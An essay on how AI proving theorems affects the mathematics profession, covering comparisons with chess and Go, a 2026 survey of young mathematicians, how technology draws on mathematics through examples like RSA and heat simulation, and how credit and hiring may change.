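Both pessimists and optimists about mathematics point to board games. In Boston Review's *Knowledge Collapse*, Michael Harris describes a syllogism circulating among mathematicians that AI solved Go, which people said it never could, and mathematics is also a game, so AI will solve it too. Barak takes comfort from chess, which he writes on Windows on Theory is "actually thriving" long after machines became unbeatable.

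He is right about the number of players. Chess.com, the largest chess site, announced in December 2022 that it had 100 million members, 25 years after Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997. That figure counts accounts rather than people, and much of the growth came from the pandemic and the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*, but superhuman programs clearly didn't put people off. The number of people who have earned the grandmaster title has more than doubled since 1997.

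Income from chess is less encouraging. The prize fund for the world championship match was $3 million in 1990 and $2.5 million in 2024, which is worth about a third as much after inflation. The two matches had very different sponsors, so chess computers may have had nothing to do with the drop. Only a small elite can live on prize money, and most other grandmasters who make a living from chess do it by coaching, writing or streaming.

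Go has had a harder time. The number of players in Japan had been falling for decades before AlphaGo and kept falling afterwards. Lee Sedol retired in 2019, three years after AlphaGo beat him, saying that even if he became the best player in the world, there would still be an opponent nobody could defeat. Other professionals carried on and played better than before, but many mathematicians will recognize his reason for stopping.

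The comparison with chess fails mainly because of who pays. A sponsor can't save money by replacing chess professionals with software, because spectators want to see which of two people will win. Most mathematicians work for universities, which could at least consider replacing them. In DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a young mathematician asks whether a university manager would rather spend $40,000 a year on a postdoctoral researcher or $2,000 on computing for a professor. These figures don't account for the teaching that postdocs do or for the professors that some of them become, but a manager who has to cut a budget might overlook both.

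Mathematics once had something like prizefights. Barak recalls that in the sixteenth century Italian mathematicians won jobs by solving equations in public duels. This gave them good reason to hide their methods from rivals, and they kept the solution of cubic equations secret. If mathematicians made their living from contests again, they would have the same reason to stop sharing ideas, and that secrecy would damage the culture the contests were supposed to save.

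The German Mathematical Society objects to the comparison for a different reason. According to DeepTech, it declared in November that mathematics is not a closed system that training can exhaust, though a board game might be. Asvin G. similarly says that a chess player can get through any game with ideas learned beforehand, but a single mathematical problem may need an idea that nobody has had yet. Both are probably right that mathematical questions won't run out, but those questions will keep mathematicians in work only if someone prefers to pay people rather than machines to pursue them.

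Jordana Cepelewicz reports two other comparisons in Quanta Magazine. One person points out that English departments mostly employ people who write about literature, not people who write it, and suggests that mathematicians could analyse AI proofs and teach them in seminars. Another predicts that mathematicians will be like pianists, who draw audiences by playing other people's compositions.

The English department is the better model, because students and universities pay for it the same way they pay for mathematics. It isn't a very safe one, since English departments in the United States have been losing students for more than a decade. Reading a new proof in number theory also takes more preparation than reading a new novel, so mathematical critics would still need something like a doctorate.

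### One subject for use and another for pleasure

Asvin G. considers a future in which machines prove whatever theorems other subjects need. People would still do mathematics for the pleasure of understanding it and for one another's company, much as friends play chess even though a phone could beat them both.

He expects the two kinds of mathematics to look different because people and computers have different strengths. People are slow and can hold only a few things in mind, so they invent concepts that shorten the work. A computer can settle the Königsberg bridge puzzle without any such concept by trying all 5,040 orders in which a walker could cross the seven bridges. With 30 bridges there are more than 10³² orders, too many to try, but Euler's method still takes a minute. A computer can use Euler's method too, but it can handle many more bridges than a person can before it needs to.

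He also describes a happier possibility, in which machines explain their proofs in terms that suit each reader, and he thinks both futures may well arrive together. When he wrote, AI couldn't yet prove deep theorems, so he asked readers to imagine a 10,000-page formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that gave no insight into why the hypothesis was true. The first real AI proof of a deep theorem was far longer than 10,000 pages.

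One difficulty with mathematics as a pastime is the time it takes to become good at it. Suppose a doctorate and the first few years of research take ten years in all, at 40 hours a week for 45 weeks a year, or 18,000 hours. An amateur who spends six hours a week on mathematics for 50 weeks a year would need 60 years to match that. Explanations from AI might halve the time to 30 years, but people who finished would still be close to retirement, with little time left to train anyone else.

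Some people train for a decade without pay. Musicians and chess players start as children, while their parents support them, and amateurs in both fields can become extremely good. But many of these children hope for a career, and professionals teach most of them. Without professional mathematicians, people learning mathematics would need a different motive and different teachers.

Amateur scholarship also has some historical precedent. Barak points out that Pierre de Fermat had a day job in law and that Charles Darwin lived on his own money. Both exchanged ideas with leading scholars by letter, so they had a community without being paid for their research. They were also unusually free to use their time as they liked. Aougab argues that what matters is giving people the time and resources to think deeply about mathematics, and that the profession of research mathematician is only a stand-in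 for this. He says it might not be so bad for the career to die if a real universal basic income gave people that time, but he would find it terribly bleak if even fewer people had it than today.

The objection to hobby mathematics is more about money than pleasure. People would probably go on enjoying mathematics, as they have with chess, but without salaries or some replacement for them, very few could afford to reach the point where they can follow current research. Universities have paid for theorems and teaching, and only indirectly for the years of thinking that came with them. Collas writes that the journey towards shared understanding "has never had a price our institution knew how to pay".

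Barak thinks mathematics without AI would be unworkable as an academic field, because anyone who cares about applications can't ignore what AI discovers. He thinks rejecting AI completely would be unwise even if mathematics were treated as a game.

### What young mathematicians expect

Whether people would do all this for pleasure is partly an empirical question, and the people best placed to answer it have already studied mathematics for several years but could still leave. Three doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, surveyed such people and published the results on 29 October 2026 as *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. They had planned a small questionnaire in their own department to gather opinions for a letter about AI, but it spread to nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, and 268 graduate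 students and postdocs replied anonymously.

Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) give the main figures:

| Subject of the question | Gloomier answer | Brighter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with a couple of months before | Lower: 69.9% | Higher: 9% |
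| Effect of AI on getting a post that can lead to tenure | Harder: 76.3% | Easier: 6.9% |
| Motivation to do research | Less: 77% | More: 10% |
| Using AI for research | Dislike it: 54.8% | Like it: 31% |

About 81% of respondents had considered changing their plans because of AI, though only 8% had decided to. More than three-quarters said they would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on. Many still use it, and among those who described how, 85% search the literature with it and 54% use it to prove particular results. DeepTech reports that about 17% of the respondents spend $200 a month of their own money on the most expensive version of ChatGPT.

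More than half of the respondents said they would rather leave than do nothing but digest and explain what AI has proved. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that understanding machine proofs will become the new profession. Some also doubted that anyone would fund large numbers of young people to do this work, and expected AI to take it over eventually.

Yet when the researchers asked respondents why they had chosen mathematics, the most common answers were to understand a field deeply and to create or appreciate beauty, followed by solving problems. They wanted understanding above all, but they still don't want a job that consists of extracting it from machines. One respondent compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks, where every plank is sound but you won't know why the bridge had to be there if you have never touched the rock in the valley.

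The respondents also said the habit of sharing ideas had been damaged, which mathematicians need whether they work for pay or for pleasure. One research group showed a visitor a problem it had struggled with for months, and they all agreed to work on it together without AI. A few days later the visitor emailed a complete proof that AI had written. Some respondents said they had stopped discussing unfinished work at conferences or listing future directions at the end of their papers. Others had taken questions to their supervisors, who told them to ask AI.

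These answers come from volunteers, and students upset about AI had more reason to fill in a questionnaire about it than others did. The answers also describe intentions, which people often don't carry out. On the other hand, the researchers collected nearly all the answers before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of results, and all of them before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A survey taken in December might well have been gloomier.

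AI may also not be the only cause of the gloom. The question about staying in academic mathematics, as Romero quotes it, is whether the chance has gone up or down, and it doesn't mention AI. For *Before the Exodus?* (2026), Azoulay, Sadun and Scur surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists shortly after the American government began cutting and freezing research grants in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points below the share who recalled feeling that way six months earlier. Those scientists were reacting to funding, and mathematicians in the United States depend on some of the same agencies. Budgets are a harder way to explain the mathematicians' answers about motivation and about losing a problem to AI, so AI is probably responsible for a good part of the gloom, but the mathematicians' survey can't separate the two causes.

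Older mathematicians have described similar feelings. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes Scott Aaronson, who no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem. Thompson (2026), in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, reports that the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin cried after the October release and said that OpenAI had "annihilated" his field of research. Steven Strogatz of Cornell described "enormous grief" but said that on some days he is exhilarated.

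Other mathematicians were more cheerful over the summer, before OpenAI's September and October announcements. For Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter talked to more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia, from prominent professors to incoming graduate students, and found many of them optimistic about their own work in the near future. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, says that AI has helped him understand ideas that interest him. He would be thrilled if he could freeze the present moment, but he can't, and he finds it understandable that students and researchers without permanent posts are "freaking out".

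The Quanta essay describes a talk Ken Ono gave at Berkeley on 10 September, two days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. He told about 150 students, postdocs and professors that they might be entering "a profession that might not even exist". They responded with anger and interrupted nearly every slide with questions. Ono, who had left academia for a job at Axiom Math, was more secure than many of his listeners, who had spent years preparing for the profession he was describing.

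Senior mathematicians have tried to respond to this worry. *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president in September asking him to declare an AI "emergency". The society instead held a meeting on 29 October. More than 300 people took part, according to Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), and over 750 more joined online, according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026). Ben Green of Oxford, who convened the meeting with Jon Keating, opened by saying that a golden age was possible but that "much of what we value is under threat".

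A week earlier, 32 mathematicians had met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) lists the training and funding of students and early-career mathematicians among their main recommendations. Green's two possibilities could both come true, since professors with permanent posts could enjoy a golden age while having too few successors.

WashU's *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* suggests that universities react slowly, and that the real disruption will begin when fewer students enrol in graduate school. Nobody knows yet whether that has started. Most American doctoral programmes close their applications in December or January, so the students who arrived in the autumn of 2026 had applied before AI solved any of the famous problems. The first applicants who can take those results into account are applying now, and universities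 will know in 2027 how many there are. Postdoc departures may show up sooner, since most postdoc contracts last two or three years.

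## Can technology draw on mathematics without mathematicians?

Governments pay for mathematics partly because people in other fields use it. If machines can supply the theorems, engineers might get everything they need while the mathematics profession shrinks.

Whether technology can draw on mathematics without mathematicians depends on how mathematics reaches it, which happens in at least four ways. Engineers use some theorems and algorithms directly. They draw on concepts that mathematicians developed long before anyone needed them. Their employers hire people trained in mathematics to do other work. Engineers also depend on mathematical checks that show when a method is safe to rely on.

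### Hardy and the secret code

In 1940 the British number theorist G. H. Hardy took comfort that "real mathematics has no effects on war". Windows on Theory quotes a passage in which he wrote that anyone was very unlikely to find a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity for many years. Armies now protect messages with number theory, and GPS, which the American military built, has to correct its clocks for relativity. Hardy was already wrong when he wrote, though he couldn't have known it, because in 1932 the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski had used a theorem about reorderings to work out the wiring of the German army's Enigma machine.

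Public-key cryptography lets strangers exchange secrets over a line that anyone can tap. The best-known scheme is RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised in 1977. In a small example, the receiver picks the primes 3 and 11 and announces their product, 33, and an exponent, 3. To send the number 4, you raise it to the power 3 to get 64, divide by 33, and send the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33, and gets the remainder 4.

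The decryption exponent, 7, is secret. In 1763 Leonhard Euler published a proof which implies that if a number shares no factor with 33, its 20th power leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 33. The 20 comes from (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). Encrypting 4 and then decrypting it raises it to the power 3 × 7 = 21, which is one more than 20, so the remainder is 4 again. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the 20 and then the 7. Real systems commonly use a 617-digit product of two primes, and nobody is known to have factored one that long.

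Engineers use a theorem of Euler's directly in cryptography, within a theory of remainders that Carl Friedrich Gauss set out in 1801 with no such use in mind. But someone had to see that the theorem applied. James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that public-key cryptography was possible in principle, but neither he nor his colleagues could find suitable mathematics for it. In 1973 the agency hired Clifford Cocks, who had been studying number theory at Oxford. A colleague described the problem to him, and he found what is essentially RSA in an evening. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997.

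The toy version also shows why a correct theorem isn't enough to make a system safe. If you send 4 with the same power, 3, but use a product of 617 digits, cubing still gives 64. Because 64 is smaller than the product, the remainder is also 64, and anyone who intercepts it can take the cube root. Euler's theorem still holds, and Lean would accept a proof that decryption always works. Real systems avoid the problem by first padding each message with random digits. Cryptographers learned about this weakness and many subtler ones by attacking RSA for decades.

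### How far is a theorem from a patent?

RSA may be an exception, so researchers have looked for more systematic evidence. *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (Madhusoodanan, 2017) describes a study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University. They used citations to connect nearly 5 million American patents, filed from 1976 to 2015, with 32 million scientific papers published from 1945 to 2013. A paper cited by a patent is at distance 1, an earlier paper cited by that paper is at distance 2, and so on.

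Of the papers cited at least once, 80% were linked to a later patent through a chain of citations, and 61% of patents were linked back to a paper. Patents were less likely to cite mathematics directly than any other field, but mathematics still had substantial indirect links to them. Patent applications came on average about six years after the papers they cited directly, and indirect links typically took less than 20 years.

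These chains can exaggerate the influence of mathematics, because people cite papers for background or out of courtesy, and after four or five citations nothing of the original idea may be left. But patents can also understate that influence. Inventors and their lawyers cite earlier work mainly to mark the legal limits of an invention, and many patents cite no papers even though their inventors say they drew on research. American law also excludes abstract ideas from patents, so an inventor can patent a system that uses a theorem, as the inventors of RSA did, but not the theorem. Shahshahani (2025) argues that this exclusion rests on a weak foundation.

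The data also cannot show links longer than 70 years, because the papers start in 1945 and the patents end in 2015. RSA, for example, uses Euler's theorem, which is two centuries older. Jones concludes that discoveries lead to practical benefits within a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years later, but his data could hardly have shown a benefit that took 100 years. Old mathematics usually reaches inventors through textbooks and courses, which leave few citations.

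Patents that cite research directly also seem to be better. They were 52% more likely than other patents to become highly cited, and Watzinger, Krieger and Schnitzer found that patents closer to science are more novel and carry greater risks and rewards. But the research may not have caused the difference, because the most capable firms may both read more science and invent better things. Both results also cover the sciences in general, so they may not hold for mathematics.

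### What the economic estimates count

Mathematicians seeking funding often quote much larger claims. In 2012 the consultancy Deloitte estimated that mathematical science research accounted for 2.8 million British jobs and £208 billion of output in 2010, or 16% of the economy. Similar studies followed in the Netherlands, France, Spain and elsewhere. A French update in 2022 put the share at 18%, and in 2024 Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences put the British figure at £495 billion, or about 20%.

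Studies of the economic value of mathematics classify some jobs as dependent on mathematical tools, count the people who do them, and credit mathematics with the output of that work. Most of these people are engineers, software developers, financial analysts and the like, and few have ever read a research paper in mathematics.

Suppose an engineer produces £90,000 of output a year and would have produced £60,000 in another job if she had never learned calculus. A study of this kind would count the full £90,000 as mathematics' contribution, but her training added only £30,000. New research may have added nothing, since calculus dates from the seventeenth century. If economists treated reading and writing the same way, they would attribute nearly the whole economy to literacy.

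The rise from 16% to 20% in Britain could come from growth in software and data jobs, or from different choices about which jobs to include, so it doesn't show that theorems became more useful either. The estimates are still a useful measure of how many people use mathematics at work, but they are much better evidence of the value of mathematical education than of the value of having people prove theorems.

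### Recognising a useful idea

GCHQ had access to Euler's theorem, which was in any introduction to number theory, but it lacked someone who would think of it. In a 1990 paper on why firms do research, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called what was missing in such cases absorptive capacity. They defined it as an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use, and argued that it depends mostly on what the organisation's staff already know.

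Cohen and Levinthal thought that firms do research both to produce inventions, as economists had usually assumed, and to be able to learn from others. They predicted that firms would spend more on their own research in industries where outside knowledge is harder to use, and spending by 1,719 business units in American manufacturing broadly fitted this prediction. They also warned that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, because it no longer knows enough to recognize important new developments.

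Jones makes a similar point about patents. Researchers at universities and other non-profits wrote nearly 80% of the papers that patents cite directly, but companies own most of the patents. He thinks one reason companies keep their own researchers is to spot useful work done elsewhere.

A mathematical idea can take more than a century to come into wide use, as the history of the Fourier transform shows. The transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. The obvious method takes about *n*² steps for *n* measurements, or a trillion for a million measurements. The fast Fourier transform takes about *n* log₂ *n*, or 20 million. Gauss had found a version of it by about 1805, but he never published it, and hardly anyone noticed when it appeared in his collected works. In 1963 the physicist Richard Garwin saw that the statistician John Tukey had a fast method and realised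 that it could help detect Soviet nuclear tests from vibrations in the ground. Garwin persuaded IBM to have James Cooley program it. Cooley and Tukey published the method in 1965, and phones, medical scanners and many other technologies now use it.

Garwin wasn't a mathematician, but he knew enough to see what Tukey's notes were good for. Today he could describe his problem to an AI system in his own words, and it would suggest the fast Fourier transform within seconds. If Ellis had been able to do the same, GCHQ might not have needed to wait for Cocks. This is the best reason to think that AI could replace people as the channel between mathematics and technology. Cohen and Levinthal's theory requires someone or something with the right prior knowledge, and AI systems have read far more mathematics than any company's staff.

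Their theory also suggests a difficulty. Ellis had a well-posed question, because he knew he was looking for a calculation that is easy to do and hard to undo. Many engineers don't know that their problem is mathematical, or they leave out the part that matters when they describe it. An AI system can ask them about the problem, but that only helps if they can answer.

### What AI has delivered so far

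AI has already found algorithms that people use. In 2023 Google DeepMind's AlphaDev found shorter routines for sorting three, four or five items, and engineers added them to a standard library for the programming language C++. The new routines sorted short lists up to 70% faster and very long ones about 1.7% faster. In 2025 the company's AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of their computing capacity. Engineers could measure both gains directly and didn't need a new theory to explain them.

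The more famous results have so far had less practical effect. In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that compute the Fourier transform and multiply whole numbers in very slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps. Many experts had believed this was impossible for multiplication. In November the company showed that, in a standard model that counts arithmetic operations, the Fourier transform requires a minimum of about *n* times the square root of log *n* operations.

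For a million measurements, log *n* is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the new count would be 4.5 times smaller than the old one, other things being equal. But such formulas ignore constant factors, and if each step of the new method took five times as much work, it would be slower at this size. The advantage also grows very slowly, reaching only about 6.3 times for a trillion measurements. The formula also omits the time spent moving data, which is a large part of the running time on modern computers.

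A 2019 result on multiplication is a discouraging precedent. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published the first method that takes about *n* log *n* steps to multiply two *n*-digit numbers, but their proof covers only numbers so long that *n* itself has more than 10³⁸ digits. Nobody seems to have shown that any of the new methods, for multiplication or for the Fourier transform, beats existing software at sizes people use. For now these algorithms matter to theorists studying the limits of computation but don't make devices such as phones faster.

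The announcement that followed in December matters much more to engineers. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They told the American government before the public, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use. The Financial Times reported that the discovery doesn't break RSA with 617-digit products.

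The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they now aim to finish moving their own systems to newer "post-quantum" standards in the first half of 2027, rather than taking several years as planned. NIST, the American standards agency, published those standards to protect against future quantum computers. They rely on different mathematics and, according to the statement, are not affected by the weaknesses.

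So AI can find mathematics that matters to technology, even where experts had been looking for years. The discovery also weakens a familiar argument for leaving safety to human specialists, since they had missed the fault. Yet the companies can recommend replacements only because cryptographers had spent years building and attacking them. Nobody has proved that the new standards are unbreakable. The companies say that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". AI can now make many of those attempts, which should make survival better evidence of security, as long as people outside the companies can find out what the AI systems tried.

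### Will experts become more valuable?

The economist Filipe Campante thinks better AI will increase the demand for human experts. In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less* (2026), he draws on an experiment that he and three colleagues ran with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Some readers tried to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones, and others only had to say where real pictures came from. The readers who saw AI pictures trusted the news less afterwards, including the news in *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, but they visited the newspaper's site more often and were more likely to keep their subscriptions.

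A source can become less reliable and more useful at the same time, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose readers judge 80% of stories correctly by themselves and 90% with a newspaper's help, so the newspaper adds ten percentage points. If convincing fakes then lower those figures to 55% and 75%, the newspaper is less reliable but adds 20 points. Campante expects the same of mathematicians. As AI produces a lot of material that looks expert but that outsiders can't judge, someone who can judge it even imperfectly becomes more useful.

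His own example doesn't fit his argument very well. Lean had checked OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but he writes as if only human experts could settle whether it was correct. A reader of mathematics who has Lean is like a newspaper reader with a nearly perfect detector of fakes, so an expert can add very little on that question. His argument works better for the questions Lean leaves open, such as whether a formal statement means what an engineer thinks it means, or whether a theorem's assumptions hold for a real machine. In the RSA example, an expert would have noticed that the message was too short.

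Campante anticipates the reply that people don't need to understand something if they can see that it works. He answers that someone still has to test it, as scientists do with drugs, so expertise would move from checking proofs to running experiments. He is probably right, but this supports having more experimenters, not more mathematicians. Even if experts become more valuable, people won't necessarily pay them. *Süddeutsche Zeitung* can charge its readers for subscriptions, but mathematicians can't easily do the same because most people who benefit from their judgement never meet them.

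### When the test comes too late

In *Headlines and inside stories*, the Caltech climate scientist Tapio Schneider (2026) has no objection to an AI weather model that nobody can explain, because forecasters can compare its predictions with the weather every day. Biologists can likewise compare AlphaFold's predicted protein shapes with measured ones. But people must trust some predictions before they can test them. Engineers can test-fly an aircraft only after building it, and a city has to size its storm drains now for rain that may not fall for decades.

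Schneider thinks engineers can use a prediction only if they can follow it from its assumptions to its result and test each step. He adds that engineers learn little from the infinite speeds in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, because the equation stops describing a real fluid before speeds become infinite. They care more about whether they can trust their computer simulations, and mathematical theories of stability, consistency and convergence provide part of the answer.

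Heat spreading along a metal bar makes a simple example. An engineer's program divides the bar into evenly spaced points and time into short steps. At each step, it adds *r* × (left neighbour + right neighbour − 2 × the point itself) to the temperature at each point. The number *r* is proportional to the time step divided by the square of the spacing. Suppose that the bar starts at 0 degrees except for one point at 1 degree:

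| Step | Temperatures when *r* = 1/4 | Temperatures when *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 1, −1, 1 |
| 2 | 0.06, 0.25, 0.38, 0.25, 0.06 | 1, −2, 3, −2, 1 |
| 3 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.23, 0.31, 0.23, 0.09, 0.02 | 1, −3, 6, −7, 6, −3, 1 |

The heat spreads out correctly when *r* is 1/4, but when *r* is 1 the program gives a temperature of −7 degrees at one point on a bar that was never colder than 0, and the numbers keep growing. An engineer who wanted a more accurate answer might halve the spacing and leave the time step alone, which multiplies *r* by four and takes it from 1/4 to 1. The engineer could predict this failure from a theorem that shows the method is stable only when *r* is at most 1/2.

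In 1928, Richard Courant, Kurt Friedrichs and Hans Lewy published a stability condition of this type for equations that describe waves. They were trying to prove that certain equations have solutions, and there were no electronic computers to run simulations. Their condition is now a standard part of training in engineering simulation.

Other errors are harder to notice than a bar at −7 degrees because they look reasonable. In 1991 the concrete base of the Sleipner A oil platform sank in a Norwegian fjord during a test. The engineers' computer model had underestimated the forces in a critical part of the walls by 47%, largely because they had divided that part too coarsely. After the accident, a more careful calculation predicted that the walls would fail at a depth of 62 metres, close to the actual depth of about 65. The mathematical theory was sound, and engineers with enough training could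 have applied it properly before anyone poured the concrete.

*How Science Works* (Highfield, 2026) describes the routine modellers now use to decide how far to trust a simulation. They verify that the program solves its equations correctly, validate the equations against the world, and estimate how uncertain the result is. Peter Coveney and Wouter Edeling have proposed a way to do some of this for neural networks by working out how uncertainty in a network's internal settings affects some of its predictions. Highfield notes that nobody has yet shown that the method can detect when a chatbot makes things up.

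Schneider makes a good case for chains of reasoning that people can inspect, but people can inspect mathematics they didn't discover. An AI system could find a new simulation method, prove that it is stable, and write the proof so that an engineer could follow it. It could also state the method's limits carefully. Before any test was possible, somebody would still have to decide whether the method's assumptions matched the aircraft. The people who certify aircraft need good judgement and solid mathematical training to do this, but few of them have published a theorem.

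### Who needs to be there?

People can use a theorem or algorithm directly without research mathematicians, and often without mathematical training. Machines can already find a better sorting routine, and an ordinary programmer can test its speed by timing it. But if a mistake would show up only after the result had been used to build a bridge or run a bank, a mathematically trained user has to check that the result's conditions hold.

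As far as anyone can tell, research mathematicians are still needed to develop concepts that find a use only decades later. The control theorist Eduardo Sontag argues that people shouldn't simply have AI produce mathematics on demand, because major advances depend on frameworks that already exist. General relativity needed the geometry of curved spaces, and quantum mechanics needed the theory of Hilbert spaces, which treats functions somewhat as if they were points. He suggests that AI systems may also have to build such frameworks in advance, and may need "a kind of mathematical culture" of their own. If they can do that, people may not be essential for this work either.

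So far AI systems have mostly solved problems that people posed. After OpenAI's October release, the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that it had made barely any progress on the central questions of the Langlands program. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, adds that even solving every problem in the program wouldn't have "solved number theory", any more than the periodic table solved chemistry. The Riemann proof in November also relied on concepts that people had already developed, and nobody yet knows whether it contains new ones.

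The Windows on Theory essay argues that even if artificial communities of researchers were as good as human ones, nobody could confirm it soon, because the benefits of basic research are unpredictable and arrive late. The mathematician Francesco Maggi (2026), in *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics*, describes a "dark age" in which independent human science declines, and expects technological output to rise spectacularly at first even then. A boom in the 2030s would therefore not show that society could do without mathematicians, since much of it would draw on concepts they had already supplied. Mathematicians cost little compared with most of what governments spend on technology, so it would be reckless to give them up before there is evidence that machines can replace them in this role.

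People who use mathematics in other jobs need mathematical training, but few need to do research. Some of their teachers probably should, and Waldinger's evidence from German departments suggests that students would suffer first if those teachers disappeared. Demand for mathematically trained people may even grow. The mathematician Po-Shen Loh thinks that keeping AI under human control will create many skilled jobs. In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, Loh (2026) argues that it is fine for people to drive faster than they can run, but not faster than they can steer. Companies that sell AI may disagree about how many people are needed to control it, and employers have not yet shown that they will pay for them.

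Checking that a method is safe usually takes trained users, but in a few important areas it takes research mathematicians. A well-educated engineer with a good AI system can check a simulation for stability. Cryptography needs research mathematicians because nobody has proved that the codes in everyday use are unbreakable, and no experiment can show it. Users of these codes depend on talented people and machines having tried and failed to break them. After December, machines will probably make most of these attempts. But if the only experts left work for the companies that own the machines, a bank or a government will have no independent way to judge a company's assurance that a code is safe.

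## How should credit, hiring and training change?

Most experts who could independently judge a company's claims work at universities, which chose them mainly for the theorems they had proved. This made sense when hardly anyone could prove a hard theorem without understanding a lot of mathematics. Now that a machine can supply the proof, universities need other ways to tell who understands the subject, and mathematicians disagree about what those should be.

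### Why theorems paid

A theorem in pure mathematics brings its author almost no direct benefit. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, notes that the benefits come later, as standing in the field, conference invitations, grants, tenure and promotion. These depend on other people crediting the author, often by citing the work. Pal and Park (2026), in *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, add that recruiters have long treated a good paper as evidence that its author understands the field, often without looking closer. This evidence was good because a proof is much easier to check than to find.

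David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, calls the rules for awarding credit in mathematics an "honor code". In his half-joking account in *The fall of the theorem economy*, definitions earn no credit, exposition counts against you, and the best jobs go to the people who proved the hardest theorems. He quotes G. H. Hardy, who wrote that "Exposition, criticism, appreciation, is work for second-rate minds." Bessis dislikes the code but thinks it kept the profession unusually fair by leaving less room for nepotism. It also tended to reward the right people, since solving a big conjecture almost always took a new concept.

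David Bessis made his name by proving a well-known conjecture about spaces that come from groups of reflections. The proof relied on a definition from an earlier preprint, which he never submitted to a journal because he couldn't face writing hundreds of pages of routine preliminaries. He considers the definition his better work, and says that the David who took the credit for the conjecture was a "social parasite" on the David who wrote the definition. Under the profession's norms he was rewarded for the wrong work, but because he had done both, the credit still went to the right person.

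It worked less well for what he considers his best theorem. He put it in a remark at the bottom of the last slide of his final conference talk, hoping a young mathematician would write out the proof. He later realised that by claiming the result he had removed anyone else's reason to do so.

A mathematics professor who commented on the essay didn't see this code among colleagues, who seemed to care more about what people brought to their particular community. The code is probably strongest at research universities, but those also train most of the people other universities hire.

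Outsiders have also relied on theorems to judge mathematicians, as the software engineer Sean Goedecke explains in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* (2026). He invents the "Goedecke set", the whole numbers whose digits add up to a prime, so 12 belongs to it and 13 doesn't. It can take years to find out whether a new concept like this is worth anything, and this one probably isn't. But anyone can see that solving a century-old problem is impressive, so famous problems gave universities and prize committees a way to reward people whose ideas they couldn't judge. Goedecke compares AI's effect on this proxy to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being useful once people start aiming at it.

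### What cheap proofs change

In *The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026), two mathematicians discuss what would happen if AI alone could solve every problem that people can solve with its help. A written proof would be worth as much to mathematics as before, but it would no longer be evidence about the person named on it. Kontorovich imagines a job candidate whose CV lists papers made by pushing some buttons in "GPT42". He asks why a committee would hire this person when he can press a button himself.

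Quick AI results can also take away the reward for slower, more useful work. In early 2026 the company Math Inc used AI to formalise Maryna Viazovska's results on the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Volunteers from the Mathlib community had been working on this for years. According to Bessis, the company drew on their work, went silent, and then announced a finished proof of 200,000 lines. The volunteers had wanted definitions and lemmas that others could reuse, which take much longer to produce than a proof that the checker accepts. Math Inc already had the credit for being first, so nobody would get much recognition for cleaning up its code. Patrick Massot, one of the experts involved, advised young people to choose less glamorous projects.

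Mathematicians explained the unit-distance disproof without a change in the rules, but someone who explains one of OpenAI's October papers can rarely expect as many readers.

Daniel Litt's *The End of Mathematics*, the published version of a talk he gave at OpenAI in August, describes year by year where this could lead if universities keep rewarding the same things. He presents it as a story, not a prediction.

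Litt's account of 2026 uses real data. The number of combinatorics papers posted to arXiv each week has risen sharply since late 2021, and the number in other fields has risen less sharply. Meanwhile, people have been posting fewer questions and answers on MathOverflow, a site where research mathematicians help one another. That decline began years ago, as people moved to Discord and similar services, but he thinks AI caused much of the drop since the start of 2025. He looked for signs that people were using the spare time to answer older questions, and found none.

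Neither trend proves that people understand less. Someone who gets a good answer from a chatbot in a minute may learn as much as they would have from MathOverflow. But thousands of other people could read an answer on MathOverflow, and whoever wrote it had to work it out.

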